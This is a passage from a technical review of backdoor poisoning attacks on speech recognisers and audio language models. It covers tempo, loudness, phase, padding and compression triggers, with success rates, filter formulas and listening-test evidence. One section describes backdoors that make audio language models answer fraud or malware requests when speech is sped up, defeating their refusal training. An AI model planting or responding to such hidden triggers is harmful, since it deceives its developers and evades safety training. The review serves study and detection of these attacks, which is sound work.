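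This leaves (1 − 1/φ) × T frames, so φ = 2 halves the word and φ = 3 shortens it to two thirds of its length. The pitch stays the same because each frame records which frequencies are present at one moment. Frames start every 16 milliseconds, so a vowel of ten frames lasts about 160 milliseconds. Repeating every frame once stretches the vowel to 320 milliseconds, but a 120 Hz voice stays at 120 Hz.

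The third step turns the spectrogram back into sound. No formula can do this exactly, because a mel spectrogram loses some of the information in the sound. RSRT uses HiFi-GAN, a neural network trained on real recordings to produce a waveform that fits a given spectrogram. During training, a second network learned to distinguish its output from real speech, which pushed HiFi-GAN towards natural-sounding results.

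The last step adds silence before and after the word to bring the clip back to its original length. If a word lasts 0.4 seconds in a one-second clip, doubling its length leaves 0.2 seconds of silence. A word longer than half a second wouldn't fit once doubled, and Yao and colleagues don't explain what happens to it.

At the settings used for the main results, RSRT changes tempo more than rhythm. When the software doubles every frame or removes every second one, the length of every sound in the word changes by the same ratio. Only partial stretching, with frames chosen at random, lengthens some sounds more than others.

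### What the model learns from a stretched word

Yao and colleagues attacked four keyword recognisers and three speech emotion recognisers. On the first version of Speech Commands, 150 to 200 poisoned samples gave attack success rates of 99.91% to 99.97%. Accuracy on clean recordings fell by at most 0.65 percentage points. The second version needed 250 to 300 samples. On two emotion datasets, 150 to 250 samples gave success rates of 97.25% to 99.89%.

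The poisoning rates are less clear. The paper equates 50 samples with 0.22% of the training data, which would make 150 to 200 samples 0.66% to 0.88%. Elsewhere it equates 500 samples with about 1%, which would make the same 150 to 200 samples 0.3% to 0.4%.

The next table shows how the success rate depends on the size of the change and the number of poisoned samples.

| Length of the word | 50 samples | 100 samples | 150 samples | 200 samples |
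|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 87.56% | 93.45% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Two thirds | 89.92% | 95.52% | 97.75% | 100% |
| 1.2 times | 10.67% | 65.67% | 78.91% | 86.75% |
| 1.5 times | 86.72% | 91.45% | 98.91% | 100% |
| Twice | 77.99% | 87.85% | 99.10% | 100% |

Every poisoned clip has been through HiFi-GAN and has pure silence around the word, while clean clips have background noise there. A model could learn either trace and ignore the timing. But clips stretched to 1.2 times have the same traces, and with 50 samples the attack almost always failed on them, so the change in timing must contribute, at least when there are few samples. A test with clips put through all four steps without any stretching would show how much the traces add.

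To check that the alteration preserved the words and voices, Yao and colleagues ran 500 clips through a transcription program and a speaker verification system. The transcription program got a little over 1% of the words wrong, and the verification system matched the altered clip to the original speaker about 98% of the time. Neither measures duration, so these checks could not have detected the trigger. Syllables are also hard to measure exactly, but that matters less when a word is twice its normal length. The study did not include a listening test.

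### Slower and faster playback

An attacker can also change the speed of the whole recording. *Speed Master* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to attack speaker identification and compares two methods, called speed mode and tempo mode.

Speed mode changes the pitch along with the speed, like a record player turning too slowly or too fast. Tempo mode keeps the pitch the same with an algorithm called WSOLA, which cuts the recording into short overlapping segments and moves them further apart or closer together. Before joining two segments, it searches for the position where their waves line up best, then fades one into the other. Without this search, the peaks of one segment could meet the troughs of the next and partly cancel them.

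The default rate is 0.8. Ye and colleagues don't give a formula for it, but they call 0.8 slow and 1.3 quick, so the rate must be a playback speed:

New length = old length ÷ rate

A 3-second clip at a rate of 0.8 therefore lasts 3 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75 seconds. If the rate multiplied the length instead, the clip would last 2.4 seconds and 0.8 would speed it up. In speed mode, the same rate also multiplies every frequency by 0.8, so a 120 Hz voice drops to 96 Hz. That drop of nearly four semitones is larger than the "slight pitch distortions" the paper mentions.

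The researchers tested both modes on two speaker recognisers and two datasets. Speed mode succeeded 98.87% to 99.63% of the time with 0.6% of the training data poisoned. Tempo mode did about as well, at 98.72% to 99.64%, but needed 2% of the data to be poisoned. Accuracy on clean recordings fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. In a later comparison, another team measured success rates of 93.77% to 98.32% for Speed Master.

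Ye and colleagues also varied the rate from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 1.1 to 1.5. This made little difference in speed mode, but in tempo mode the success rate fell below 90% at 1.1. They point out that a rate of 1.1 shortens a clip by 9%, slightly less than the 11% by which 0.9 lengthens it, and that tempo mode alters the recording less than speed mode does. Speed mode in effect changes pitch and tempo together, and even at 1.1 it raises the voice by more than one and a half semitones. This probably explains why it works with small rate changes and needs fewer poisoned samples.

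The attack also worked over the air. The researchers played 100 tempo-mode clips through a loudspeaker in a conference room, and about 90% succeeded on both models. They had added simulated echoes and noise during training to prepare the models for this. However, they report that Speed Master performs poorly when the poisoned clips keep their correct labels.

Developers often add copies of their recordings at slightly different speeds to the training data to make a model more robust. If the copies keep the right speaker's name, the model trains on many slow recordings that don't belong to the target, which might weaken the attack. *Speed Master* doesn't test this.

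### Loudness that rises and falls

The study of modulation by Cai and colleagues, described earlier for its wavering trigger, has a second trigger that changes only loudness. The attacker multiplies the recording y(t) by a slow wave:

A(t) = a_center + a_range × sin(2πnt ÷ T)

Here T is the length of the clip and n is the number of times the loudness rises and falls. In the main tests, n is 3 and A(t) varies between 0.3 and 2.0, so a_center is 1.15 and a_range is 0.85. In a six-second clip, each rise and fall takes two seconds.

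A listener would hear the voice swell and fade three times. At the loudest point, the voice has twice its original amplitude, and at the quietest it has less than a third. The difference between the two is

20 × log₁₀(2.0 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 16.5 dB

Apart from echoes, the effect is like a speaker moving from 15 centimetres to one metre from the microphone and back. If the recording is loud, doubling its amplitude could also exceed the highest value the file can hold, which would add distortion unless the software turns the clip down.

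With 5% of the training data poisoned, the trigger succeeded 94.76% to 97.98% of the time on four speaker recognisers and two datasets. Over the air, it succeeded 81% of the time on average. Larger swings in loudness worked better. With the smallest swing Cai and colleagues tested, 10.5 dB (A(t) between 0.3 and 1.0), the attack succeeded 83.23% to 88.76% of the time.

The team's wavering trigger uses the wave

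m(t) = sin(φ(t)), where φ(t) = 2π∫₀ᵗ f(τ)dτ

and f is the wave's changing frequency. The loudness trigger is gentler because A(t), unlike this wave, never reaches zero and so never silences the voice. Thirty volunteers judged 96.6% of clips with the loudness trigger natural, and 90.6% of clips with the other one. The second figure is surprisingly high for a voice that keeps cutting out, so the software may do something other than the multiplication that the paper describes.

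### Speech rate in audio language models

An audio language model takes speech as input and answers in text or speech. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that make a model answer such requests when the speech has a certain property. Krčo and colleagues consider this study one of the closest to their own work on voice triggers. They say it differs in that the attacker must alter the audio when the model is in use.

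The researchers compared five triggers: a change of speed, a change of volume, background noise, an emotion and an accent. They poisoned 5% of a set of 2,000 requests about topics such as fraud, malware and physical harm, and added 1,000 harmless conversations to the training data to keep the models useful. They attacked Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o.

The change of speed worked on every triggered request in the researchers' own test set, for all three models. Without the trigger, the models refused every request. On three other sets of dangerous requests, the speed trigger succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. The change of volume succeeded only 3.4% to 6.2% of the time on the main test set.

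Lin and colleagues conclude that the models are less sensitive to volume. Other explanations are that software often evens out the volume before the audio reaches a model, and that ordinary recordings already differ in volume, so the trigger doesn't stand out. Neither effect would prevent the attack by Cai and colleagues, because turning a whole clip up or down doesn't change the pattern of rises and falls within it. That may be why a changing volume worked as a trigger when a constant one didn't, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

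Lin and colleagues don't state in the main text how much they changed the speed. They define a factor β, with values above 1 meaning faster speech, but their formula places the segments β times as far apart as before, so a β above 1 would make the speech longer and slower. They judge stealth by whether the training error follows its usual course, which matters to someone monitoring the training but not to someone listening to the recordings.

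### Which changes could a listener miss?

A listener who could compare the audio with the original would notice most of these tempo changes. Quené (2007), in *On the just noticeable difference for tempo in speech*, asked listeners to compare recordings from several speakers and estimated a just-noticeable difference of about 5%. Other methods have given figures of 10% to 15%. Speed Master's default rate of 0.8 is a change of 20%, and RSRT's main settings halve or double the tempo.

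The most plausible exception is Speed Master's tempo mode at a rate of 1.1. This rate is above Quené's threshold but close to some of the others, so an inattentive listener could miss the change. However, this is also the setting where the attack's success rate fell below 90%. In speed mode, the attack keeps its high success rate at 1.1, but the change in pitch makes the trigger noticeable.

The just-noticeable difference in speed also depends on the starting tempo. In *A Study of Rate Discrimination of Time-Compressed Speech*, Stifelman found that it grows as speech gets faster, so the same percentage change should be harder to notice in a recording of a fast talker.

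Without the original for comparison, listeners can only judge whether the pace sounds natural. A preliminary test mentioned in *Can you hear my age?* found that a 20% change made some voices sound "strange" to untrained listeners, while a 10% change did not. But *The Interaction of Target and Masker Speech in Competing Speech Perception* changed speech that averaged 4.5 syllables per second to 3 and 6, a change of a third in either direction, after checking with three phoneticians that these rates sounded natural. The right limit probably depends on the voice, since a slow talker slowed down ends up at a more extreme pace than a fast one. Speed Master's default lies in this uncertain range, while a word at half or double its normal speed is well outside it.

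A change of rhythm might be easier to hide than a change of tempo. In *Perception of speech rhythm in second language*, listeners sorted strings of "sasasa" by how fast they were and ignored how much the sounds varied in length. An attacker could therefore lengthen some sounds and shorten others without changing the tempo. None of these studies tests such a trigger on its own, and the trigger might be more noticeable in real words, where people know roughly how long each sound should be.

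The comparison is less exact for loudness. In laboratory tests with steady noise, practised listeners can detect a slow rise and fall of about 1 dB. The main trigger used by Cai and colleagues swings by 16.5 dB, and their smallest by 10.5 dB. Speech hides such changes better than steady noise because its loudness varies greatly between vowels, consonants and pauses. Even so, someone comparing the original and altered clips should hear the voice fade to less than a third of its amplitude. Someone who hears only the altered clip may assume the speaker moved away from the microphone.

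### People who naturally speak slowly

Ye and colleagues argue that their trigger is stealthy because people often change how fast they speak. Quené found that one person's tempo typically varies by more than the just-noticeable difference, which supports this premise. *Multi-parametric analysis of speech timing in inter-talker identical twin pairs* lists speaking style, dialect, age and emotional state among the causes of variation. But this variation is also a risk for the attacker, because an ordinary slow speaker might set off the backdoor by accident.

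Clean recordings seem to have rarely activated the backdoor in the Speed Master tests, since accuracy on them would otherwise have fallen by more than 0.7 percentage points. However, one of the two datasets was LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobook recordings. A study cited in the paper on twins found that people spoke fastest and paused least when reading aloud, and spoke more slowly when retelling a text. A backdoor that responds to slow speech could therefore activate more often in everyday use than it does on audiobooks.

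A model may be able to distinguish naturally slow speech from speech slowed by software. People who slow down tend to lengthen pauses and vowels more than consonants, while WSOLA stretches everything by about the same ratio and can leave small flaws where it joins segments. None of the studies of speed and rhythm reports testing a backdoored model on people asked to talk slowly. Such a test would show whether ordinary slow speakers trigger the backdoor by accident and whether an attacker could activate it live, without software.

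An average can also hide accidental activations concentrated among a few people. Krčo and colleagues tested the largest Whisper model, with its backdoor tied to Judi Dench's voice, on 16 other speakers with her accent. The backdoor activated on 22 clips, all from just two of the speakers. If a tempo backdoor behaved the same way, most users would never set it off, but a few slow speakers might do so repeatedly and complain.

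Ordinary speech should be less likely to set off the loudness trigger by accident, because few people get louder and quieter three times at even intervals over a whole clip. Accidental triggering is also less likely to expose the backdoors in audio language models, even if natural changes of pace set them off. Someone who speaks at the trigger speed and asks about the weather should get a normal answer, and only a dangerous request would reveal that the model no longer refuses.

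## Can phase, padding or compression carry a trigger without a listener noticing?

Most triggers that alter speed, rhythm or loudness are easy to hear next to the original recording. Other attackers leave the pace, pitch and voice unchanged. They shift some frequencies by a few milliseconds (phase), add a brief silence after the speech (padding), or apply MP3-style compression. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect audio backdoors, describes phase and padding triggers as attempts to reduce the audible difference a trigger makes, but it tested neither kind.

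### What a change of phase does to a sound

Phase appeals to attackers because people are less sensitive to many changes in phase than to changes in energy, and because the spectrograms an investigator would examine omit phase. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Recognition Using Phase-Injection Hidden Trigger* (2023) introduces PhaseBack, an early phase-based attack that relies on the limits of human hearing, with the argument that "the human ear is insensitive to phase information".

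The idea that listeners are largely insensitive to phase goes back to the 19th-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. If someone plays a 200 Hz tone and a 400 Hz tone together, then repeats them with the higher tone delayed by a quarter of its cycle (about 0.6 milliseconds), the combined wave has a different shape, but most people would hear little or no difference. Møller, Minnaar and colleagues (2007), in *On the Audibility of All-Pass Phase in Electroacoustical Transfer Functions*, confirm that insensitivity to phase was Helmholtz's main conclusion, but add that he carefully pointed out the limits of his experiments. Later researchers found several exceptions. A change of phase can alter the tone colour or pitch of a complex tone, and it can make a short, sharp sound very different.

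Playing a recording of "stop" backwards keeps the magnitude of every frequency over the whole clip and changes only the phases, yet nobody would recognise the word. The phases of a whole recording contain the information about when each sound happens, so a phase change is hard to hear only if it moves the sounds very little in time.

Engineers measure this movement with the group delay:

τ(ω) = −dφ ÷ dω

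Here φ is the phase shift that a device or filter causes, and ω is the frequency. Møller and colleagues explain that group delay is how much later the rises and falls in loudness of a narrow band of frequencies come out. It is large where the phase shift changes steeply with frequency. A group delay of 5 milliseconds at 1 kHz makes a short burst of sound around 1 kHz arrive 5 milliseconds late. If every frequency has the same group delay, the whole recording just starts later.

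### Fixed phases and borrowed phases

To plant PhaseBack, the attacker uses the short-time Fourier transform to convert a recording to magnitudes and phases, sets the phase of a few chosen frequencies to a fixed value, and converts the result back into sound. Xiong and colleagues used a transform with frequencies spaced 31.25 Hz apart, up to 8 kHz. They changed only the five from about 31 to 156 Hz, giving each a phase of 1.0, which is about a sixth of a cycle if the figure is in radians, as is usual. In their 2023 paper, they point out that changing a few frequencies alters the whole waveform, and argue that this makes the attack more effective.

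StealthPhase, from 2025, copies phases from a reference recording of speech instead. In the version that Xiong and colleagues tested, the attacker replaces the phase of the highest 150 frequency steps, which cover roughly 3.3 to 8 kHz. The magnitudes still come from the original speaker.

Xiong and colleagues designed their own attack, GDBACK, to avoid giving different clips the same phase. The attacker adds the same phase shift to each clip's existing phase.

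| Attack | Change to the phase | Main frequencies in the tests | What poisoned clips share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhaseBack | Replaces it with one fixed value | 31 to 156 Hz | The phase itself |
| StealthPhase | Replaces it with phases from a reference recording | 3.3 to 8 kHz | The phase itself |
| GDBACK | Adds a shift that depends on frequency | Around 4 kHz | The change of phase |

Many speech models receive only magnitudes, so it isn't obvious how they could learn any of these triggers. Xiong and colleagues did not trace which features their networks used, but the way the transform works suggests an explanation for the attacks that replace the phase. In an ordinary recording, the phases in overlapping windows are consistent with each other because the windows contain part of the same wave. An attacker who overwrites those phases makes them inconsistent.

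Suppose that the windows start 10 milliseconds apart and the attacker sets the phase at 125 Hz to the same value at the start of every window. A 125 Hz wave completes one and a quarter cycles in 10 milliseconds, so when a new window begins, the wave from the previous window is a quarter of a cycle ahead of the wave in the new one. Where the two windows overlap with equal weight, the waves partly cancel, and their sum has about 71% of the amplitude it would have if they were in step. At 100 Hz, exactly one cycle fits into 10 milliseconds, so the waves are in step and don't cancel.

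The attacker in this example changed only phases, but the finished recording is weaker at 125 Hz. Every poisoned clip is weakened at the same frequencies, so a model that takes magnitudes as input could learn the pattern. Phases taken from another recording don't fit the new magnitudes either, so StealthPhase probably leaves traces of its own.

If this explanation is right, the ear's insensitivity to phase isn't enough to show that PhaseBack is stealthy, because the energy of the sound changes too. The affected range includes the pitch of a typical man's voice, around 120 Hz. Listeners might miss a weaker fundamental, because they also work out the pitch from the overtones. But they could still hear a change of timing. *On the Audibility of Group Delay Distortion at Low Frequencies*, a paper for audio engineers, reports that people can clearly hear differences in group delay at low frequencies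 when they compare audio systems.

### The filter in GDBACK

GDBACK uses an all-pass filter, which lets every frequency through at full strength but delays some more than others. One section of the filter has the formula

A(z) = (r² − 2r cos(ω_c) z⁻¹ + z⁻²) ÷ (1 − 2r cos(ω_c) z⁻¹ + r² z⁻²)

where z⁻¹ stands for a delay of one sample. The centre frequency f_c, where the delay is greatest, enters the formula as the angle ω_c = 2πf_c ÷ f_s, and f_s is the sampling rate. The pole radius r, between 0 and 1, sets how narrowly the filter concentrates the delay around the centre. The attacker passes the clip through K identical sections in a row, so the complete filter is A(z)^K.

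By default, r is 0.9, f_c is 4 kHz and K is 10, with a sampling rate of 16 kHz. The angle ω_c is then 90 degrees and its cosine is zero, which reduces each section to

y[n] = 0.81x[n] + x[n − 2] − 0.81y[n − 2]

Here x[n] is the current input and y[n] is the current output. The attacker needs no stand-in model, reference recording or search for the best trigger. With this one setting and 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 94.66% to 99.70% of the time on three speaker recognisers and two datasets.

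Liski, Mäkivirta and Välimäki (2021), in *Audibility of Group-Delay Equalization*, used the same kind of section in listening tests. Their formula for its group delay, in samples, can be rearranged and multiplied by K:

τ(ω) = K × [(1 − r²) ÷ (1 + r² − 2r cos(ω − ω_c)) + (1 − r²) ÷ (1 + r² − 2r cos(ω + ω_c))]

At the centre frequency, the first fraction is 0.19 ÷ 0.01 = 19 and the second is about 0.05, so ten sections delay the sound by about 190 samples, or 12 milliseconds at 16 kHz. At very low frequencies, each fraction is 0.19 ÷ 1.81, or about 0.105, so ten sections delay the sound by 2.1 samples, or about 0.1 milliseconds. The delay rises to 0.3 milliseconds at 2 kHz, 0.8 at 3 kHz and 2.7 at 3.5 kHz. It is more than half its peak between about 3.7 and 4.3 kHz.

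The filter leaves a steady 4 kHz tone unchanged, even though the delay is greatest there. Each section shifts the tone by half a cycle, so ten sections shift it by exactly five cycles, which brings it back into line with the original. Only changes in the tone arrive late. If the tone stops, the filtered version continues for about 12 milliseconds. A click, which contains every frequency at once, would come out as a click followed by two very short glides, one rising and one falling towards 4 kHz.

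### Can people hear a 12-millisecond delay?

In 1978, Blauert and Laws played seven listeners clicks lasting 25 microseconds, with and without an all-pass filter. They chose clicks because people had been most sensitive to them in preliminary tests with many signals. The listeners began to notice a group delay of 0.9 milliseconds at 2 kHz, 1.3 at 4 kHz and 1.9 at 8 kHz, and training lowered these thresholds considerably.

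Later studies with clicks gave similar figures. Møller and colleagues let listeners adjust the filter until they could just hear its effect, a faint ringing after the click. The threshold was about 1.6 milliseconds at every centre frequency from 1 to 12 kHz. Flanagan and colleagues found about the same threshold with headphones, and a slightly higher one with loudspeakers in a room with little echo.

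Liski and colleagues found lower thresholds in an ABX test with headphones. They used a synthetic click with more of its energy at low and middle frequencies than an ordinary click. On average, listeners noticed when part of the click arrived 0.64 milliseconds late or 0.56 milliseconds early.

GDBACK's peak delay is about nine times the threshold Blauert and Laws found at 4 kHz, and almost nineteen times the lowest threshold Liski and colleagues found for a late sound. Someone who compared a click with and without the filter through headphones would almost certainly hear the difference. Even a single section has a delay of 1.2 milliseconds at its centre, close to these thresholds.

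Speech is a much less sensitive test. Møller and colleagues note that speech and music often mask the ringing, because other sounds follow before it dies away. Liski and colleagues found that a recording of castanets concealed a delay better than their clicks did, and that a synthetic hi-hat cymbal, a burst of noise that took 80 milliseconds to fade by 60 dB, hid it. An "s" is also a burst of noise and lasts longer, so a listener is unlikely to notice if a narrow band of it arrives 12 milliseconds late.

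A "t" or "k" is more revealing because it begins with a short burst that can have plenty of energy near 4 kHz, and a three-second clip may contain several of these sounds. Lipshitz and colleagues found that all-pass filters had weaker effects on natural sounds than on artificial ones, but listeners could still hear some of the effects. Their filters had centre frequencies up to about 3 kHz and differed from GDBACK's.

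The published thresholds therefore don't show that the trigger is indistinguishable from clean speech, but it is much more likely to sound natural. Liski and colleagues point out that a loudspeaker's group delay can vary by several tens of milliseconds in an ordinary room, so people often hear speech with timing errors larger than GDBACK's.

### How a spectrogram could reveal the delay

A delay of 12 milliseconds is slightly longer than the usual 10 milliseconds between windows, so sound near 4 kHz appears about one column late in the spectrogram. A "t" that begins in the fortieth column at other frequencies begins in the forty-first near 4 kHz. With the common setting of 80 mel bands, about four bands have more than half the peak delay.

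A model that takes magnitudes as input could learn this pattern, because four bands out of 80 always lag behind their neighbours, whoever is speaking, even though the total energy in each band stays the same over the clip. It would also explain why the trigger is hard to see. Xiong and colleagues found no conspicuous change in the mel spectrogram or the waveform, and a lag of one column out of about 300 is difficult to spot by eye.

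The explanation fits the results but remains an inference. Researchers could test it by moving those four bands one column to the right in a clean spectrogram, without the filter. If the backdoor still activated, the lag alone would be enough to trigger it. The trigger doesn't depend on mel features, since it also worked on RawNet3, with success rates of 94.89% and 96.24%. RawNet3 receives the raw waveform, so it could learn from the phases directly.

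### What activates the backdoor

Xiong and colleagues tested a poisoned ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker recogniser that receives spectral features, on altered versions of 1,000 recordings of people other than the target. The model assigned 99.80% of them to the target when the researchers kept only the filter's effect on phase, and 0.30% when they kept only its effect on magnitude. When they reversed the filter, the model assigned 0.10% to the target, no more than for clean recordings.

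These results show that the phase change activates the backdoor. If the software had left some other flaw in the recordings, such as a slight loss of treble, the magnitude-only clips should have activated it too. But they are weaker evidence of what the network detects. If the researchers separated phase from magnitude over the whole clip, the phase-only clips were almost the same as ordinary triggered clips, and the magnitude-only clips were almost the same as clean ones, because an all-pass filter doesn't change the magnitudes. The test would be more informative if they separated the two window by window, but the paper doesn't specify which method they used.

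The researchers also shifted the filter's centre frequency without retraining the model. Moving it from 4 kHz to 3.5 kHz reduced the attack success rate from 98.70% to 0.90%, and moving it to 4.5 kHz reduced the rate to 1.50%. Larger shifts reduced it to zero. A filter centred at 3.5 kHz delays sound at 4 kHz by less than 3 milliseconds, so the attack apparently works only when the delay is at the right frequency.

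They then varied the pole radius and the number of sections. The table lists these results by peak delay, calculated with the formula above.

| Filter setting | Peak delay | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.50, 10 sections | 2.1 ms | 0.0% |
| r = 0.90, 2 sections | 2.4 ms | 0.6% |
| r = 0.70, 10 sections | 3.7 ms | 1.9% |
| r = 0.90, 4 sections | 4.8 ms | 16.6% |
| r = 0.80, 10 sections | 5.7 ms | 39.2% |
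| r = 0.90, 6 sections | 7.1 ms | 67.9% |
| r = 0.85, 10 sections | 7.8 ms | 85.3% |
| r = 0.90, 8 sections | 9.5 ms | 94.4% |
| r = 0.90, 10 sections (default) | 11.9 ms | 98.7% |
| r = 0.90, 12 sections | 14.3 ms | 99.8% |
| r = 0.95, 10 sections | 24.4 ms | 99.7% |
| r = 0.98, 10 sections | 61.9 ms | 95.7% |

The success rate rises steadily with the peak delay up to about 14 milliseconds, whether the researchers changed r or K. Because the two settings alter the filter in different ways, this supports the idea that the network responds to late sound near 4 kHz. The success rate may drop slightly at r = 0.98 because the delay is then confined to a band about 100 Hz wide, narrower than a typical mel band at that frequency.

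The trigger succeeded less than 1% of the time at a delay of 2.4 milliseconds, which is above all the average thresholds in the previous section for hearing a delay in a click. This model was trained on a 12-millisecond delay, so it would not be expected to respond to a smaller one. But Xiong and colleagues also trained new models with weaker filters, and the success rate stayed low when the pole radius or the number of sections was small. The attack worked over a wide range of centre frequencies as long as the attacker used the same one in training and afterwards. An attacker could therefore move the delay to frequencies where it is less noticeable, but would probably still need several milliseconds of it. These tests used a 5% poisoning rate, and a smaller delay might work with more poisoned samples.

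The trigger depends on how late the sound near 4 kHz is compared with the rest, so delaying the entire clip makes no difference. The success rate stayed at 99.8% when the researchers shifted triggered clips by 80 milliseconds, and it barely changed when they turned the volume up or down by a fifth.

### A short silence at the end

The attack in *Breaking Speaker Recognition with PaddingBack* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2023) leaves the speech unchanged and adds 600 samples (37.5 milliseconds at 16 kHz) to the end of the clip. In one version, these samples are all zeros, which is silence. The other version uses wrap padding, which normally means copying the beginning of a clip onto its end.

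With 10% of the training data poisoned, the silent version succeeded 99.44% to 99.87% of the time on two speaker recognisers and two datasets, and the wrapped version succeeded 98.80% to 99.54% of the time. Accuracy on clean recordings fell by less than one percentage point. PhaseBack succeeded 98.71% to 99.49% of the time in the same comparison. The padding attack also worked with 400 to 800 samples of padding. Ye and colleagues report that success changed little once the poisoning rate passed a threshold between 2% and 10%.

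Like the silence that the rhythm attack adds around a word, the zeros stand out from the background noise of real recordings. A run of 600 zeros can fill one or two 25-millisecond windows. In a log-mel spectrogram, those windows have the lowest value the software allows, far below the quietest pause in the speech. RawNet3 receives the trigger as a run of identical numbers. It is less clear why wrap padding works, since the added samples differ from clip to clip. The model may learn the sudden jump in the waveform where the end of the clip meets the copied beginning.

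Silent padding is more likely to be indistinguishable from the original than any phase trigger, because it only adds 37.5 milliseconds of silence to the end of the clip. A listener would hear no difference unless another recording followed immediately and started slightly late. This holds only if the padding makes the clip longer. In a later retest, Xiong and colleagues kept the original length, so the padding must have replaced some of the recording. If that cut into the last word, a listener could notice.

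Wrap padding is easier to hear. If the clip begins with a pause, the attacker adds only a little background noise. If it begins in the middle of a word, a fragment of voice follows the last word, possibly with a click at the join. Ye and colleagues call the attack inaudible and describe the poisoned speech as nearly indistinguishable from clean speech. They mention listening tests, but the paper gives neither the number of listeners nor any scores, and refers readers to a website for the full experiment.

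A loudspeaker can't deliver the silent trigger. If an attacker plays a padded clip in a room, the microphone records room noise during those 37.5 milliseconds instead of zeros, so the attacker currently has to edit the file. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that an over-the-air attack would need additional training, for example to cope with changes in position and environment.

### Compression as a trigger

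MP3 and similar compression formats are designed to change a recording without anyone noticing. The software divides the sound into short blocks and frequency bands, then estimates how much noise each band can mask. It stores each band with just enough precision to keep the rounding errors below that level, and usually discards the highest frequencies. Most people can't tell the result from the original at high quality settings, but at low settings it sounds dull or watery.

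The rounding errors from compression could serve as a trigger for a speech model. They differ from clip to clip because they depend on the speech, but the same rules always produce them. The losses also occur in similar parts of the spectrum, such as the highest frequencies and the weak bands next to strong ones.

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CBA* (compression-based backdoor attack), use audio compression to make a different trigger for each recording. They argue that most earlier audio triggers were either audible or the same in every sample. They also use steps they call fusion and iterative optimisation, which they say keep the trigger effective and stealthy. These extra steps suggest that compression alone didn't produce a good enough trigger, and they mean that a poisoned clip differs from an ordinary compressed file.

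Hiding a trigger in compression's rounding errors relies on masking, which is a better foundation than the claim that people can't hear phase, because engineers have tuned compression software with decades of listening tests. But those tests apply only to the standard software at a given quality setting. If an attacker increases the rounding errors so that a model can learn them more easily, or adds something else to the signal, the tests no longer guarantee that a listener will miss the change.

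### Do ordinary processing steps avoid suspicion?

Ye and colleagues also argue that a user who finds the padding will have "no reasonable grounds for suspicion", because developers often pad recordings themselves. The same argument could apply to compression, since almost everyone has handled an MP3 file. Either trigger would then escape suspicion even if an investigator saw it, unlike a converted voice or an ultrasonic tone.

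Silence at the end of a single file can convincingly pass as ordinary padding, because models often need clips of equal length and software commonly fills the short ones with zeros. An investigator who finds 37.5 milliseconds of silence at the end of one recording would learn very little from it.

The added zeros look much less like routine padding across a whole dataset. Routine padding brings clips to the same final length, so the number of zeros varies between clips and speakers. PaddingBack adds exactly 600 zeros to each poisoned clip and labels all of these clips as the same speaker. A simple program that counts the zeros at the end of each file would find the pattern in minutes. As with voice conversion, the voices would also reveal the attack, because at a poisoning rate of 10% nearly all the recordings under the target's name would belong to other people.

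Using a common processing step as a trigger also creates a risk for the attacker, because the victim may use the same step. As with changes of speed, the backdoor could be weakened if the developer pads correctly labelled clean clips for training. If the system pads clips only after training, ordinary users who speak too briefly could set off the backdoor. Several customers would then be identified as the same person, which would prompt an investigation. Ye and colleagues tested whether matching padding activates the backdoor, but did not report what happens when a model trained on padding of 600 zeros receives 300 or 5,000.

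The same problem affects compression. LibriSpeech comes from audiobooks that volunteers published as MP3 files, and VoxCeleb1 comes from compressed online videos. If compression in general were the trigger, almost every clean clip would already contain it. An attacker therefore needs a kind of compression that is rare in the training data. But a kind that is rare in audiobooks may be common in phone calls, and a backdoor that responds to it could identify most callers as the target.

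GDBACK is less likely to be triggered by accident. Loudspeakers, microphones and rooms all change the phase of speech, but few would delay a narrow band around 4 kHz by the right amount. Xiong and colleagues passed clean recordings through random all-pass filters, and accuracy barely changed on two of their networks and fell by about one percentage point on the third. If the filters had often activated the backdoor, accuracy would have dropped much further.

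Another of their tests leaves a doubt. They filtered out everything above 3.4 kHz, about the upper limit of a traditional telephone line, which should have removed most of the trigger because the delay is greatest at 4 kHz. Yet ECAPA-TDNN still assigned 98.92% of triggered clips to the target, and x-vector, another network that uses spectral features, assigned 96.82%. Both networks' accuracy on clean clips fell to between 13% and 14%.

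The networks may be responding to the smaller delays below 3.4 kHz, or the missing treble may itself push recordings towards the target, with or without the trigger. If the missing treble is responsible, anyone who calls by telephone might be identified as the target. It can't be the main explanation for RawNet3, which still identified 94.13% of the clean clips correctly after the same treatment, while assigning 98.21% of the triggered ones to the target. For the other two networks, the answer depends on which speakers they chose for the clean clips they got wrong, and Xiong and colleagues report only that those choices were wrong. If the errors were spread evenly over the other 250 speakers, each would receive about 0.3% of the clips, so a large share for the target would be easy to recognise.

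## Do listening tests and quality scores agree on what goes unnoticed?

Studies of phase and padding triggers mostly use software to judge how a recording sounds, while some studies of pitch and voice triggers ask people. The two methods can give very different results. One trigger, pitch boosting and sound masking (PBSM), raises the pitch of the voice and adds a short high-pitched signal. Listeners in one study found 98% of PBSM clips natural, but in another study, software that predicts listeners' ratings scored PBSM near the bottom of the scale.

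Part of the difficulty is that researchers use the same word, "stealthy", for answers to five different questions.

| Question | Usual measure | Needs the original? | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can listeners tell two clips apart? | ABX test | Yes | Little, if enough people took part |
| Does the clip sound natural alone? | Share of clips that listeners call natural | No | Whether the clip differs from the original |
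| Can people make out the words? | Word recognition test, or a transcription program's error rate | Only the correct words | Whether the voice sounds strange |
| How good is the sound? | Mean opinion score, or software that predicts it | Usually not | Whether the speaker, pitch or pace has changed |
| How far has the waveform moved? | Signal-to-noise ratio | Yes | Whether anyone can hear the change |

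A mean opinion score is the average of listeners' ratings of recordings on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). None of the attack studies compared below reports an ABX test; they rely on the last four kinds of measure.

### When the waveform moves but the sound doesn't

The signal-to-noise ratio treats every difference between two recordings as noise. For an added tone this makes sense, because the difference is the tone. For a change of phase it can be badly wrong. Suppose somebody multiplies every value in a recording by −1. This turns the waveform upside down, and hardly anyone would hear a change. But the difference between the two recordings is twice as large as the recording itself and has four times its power, so the ratio is

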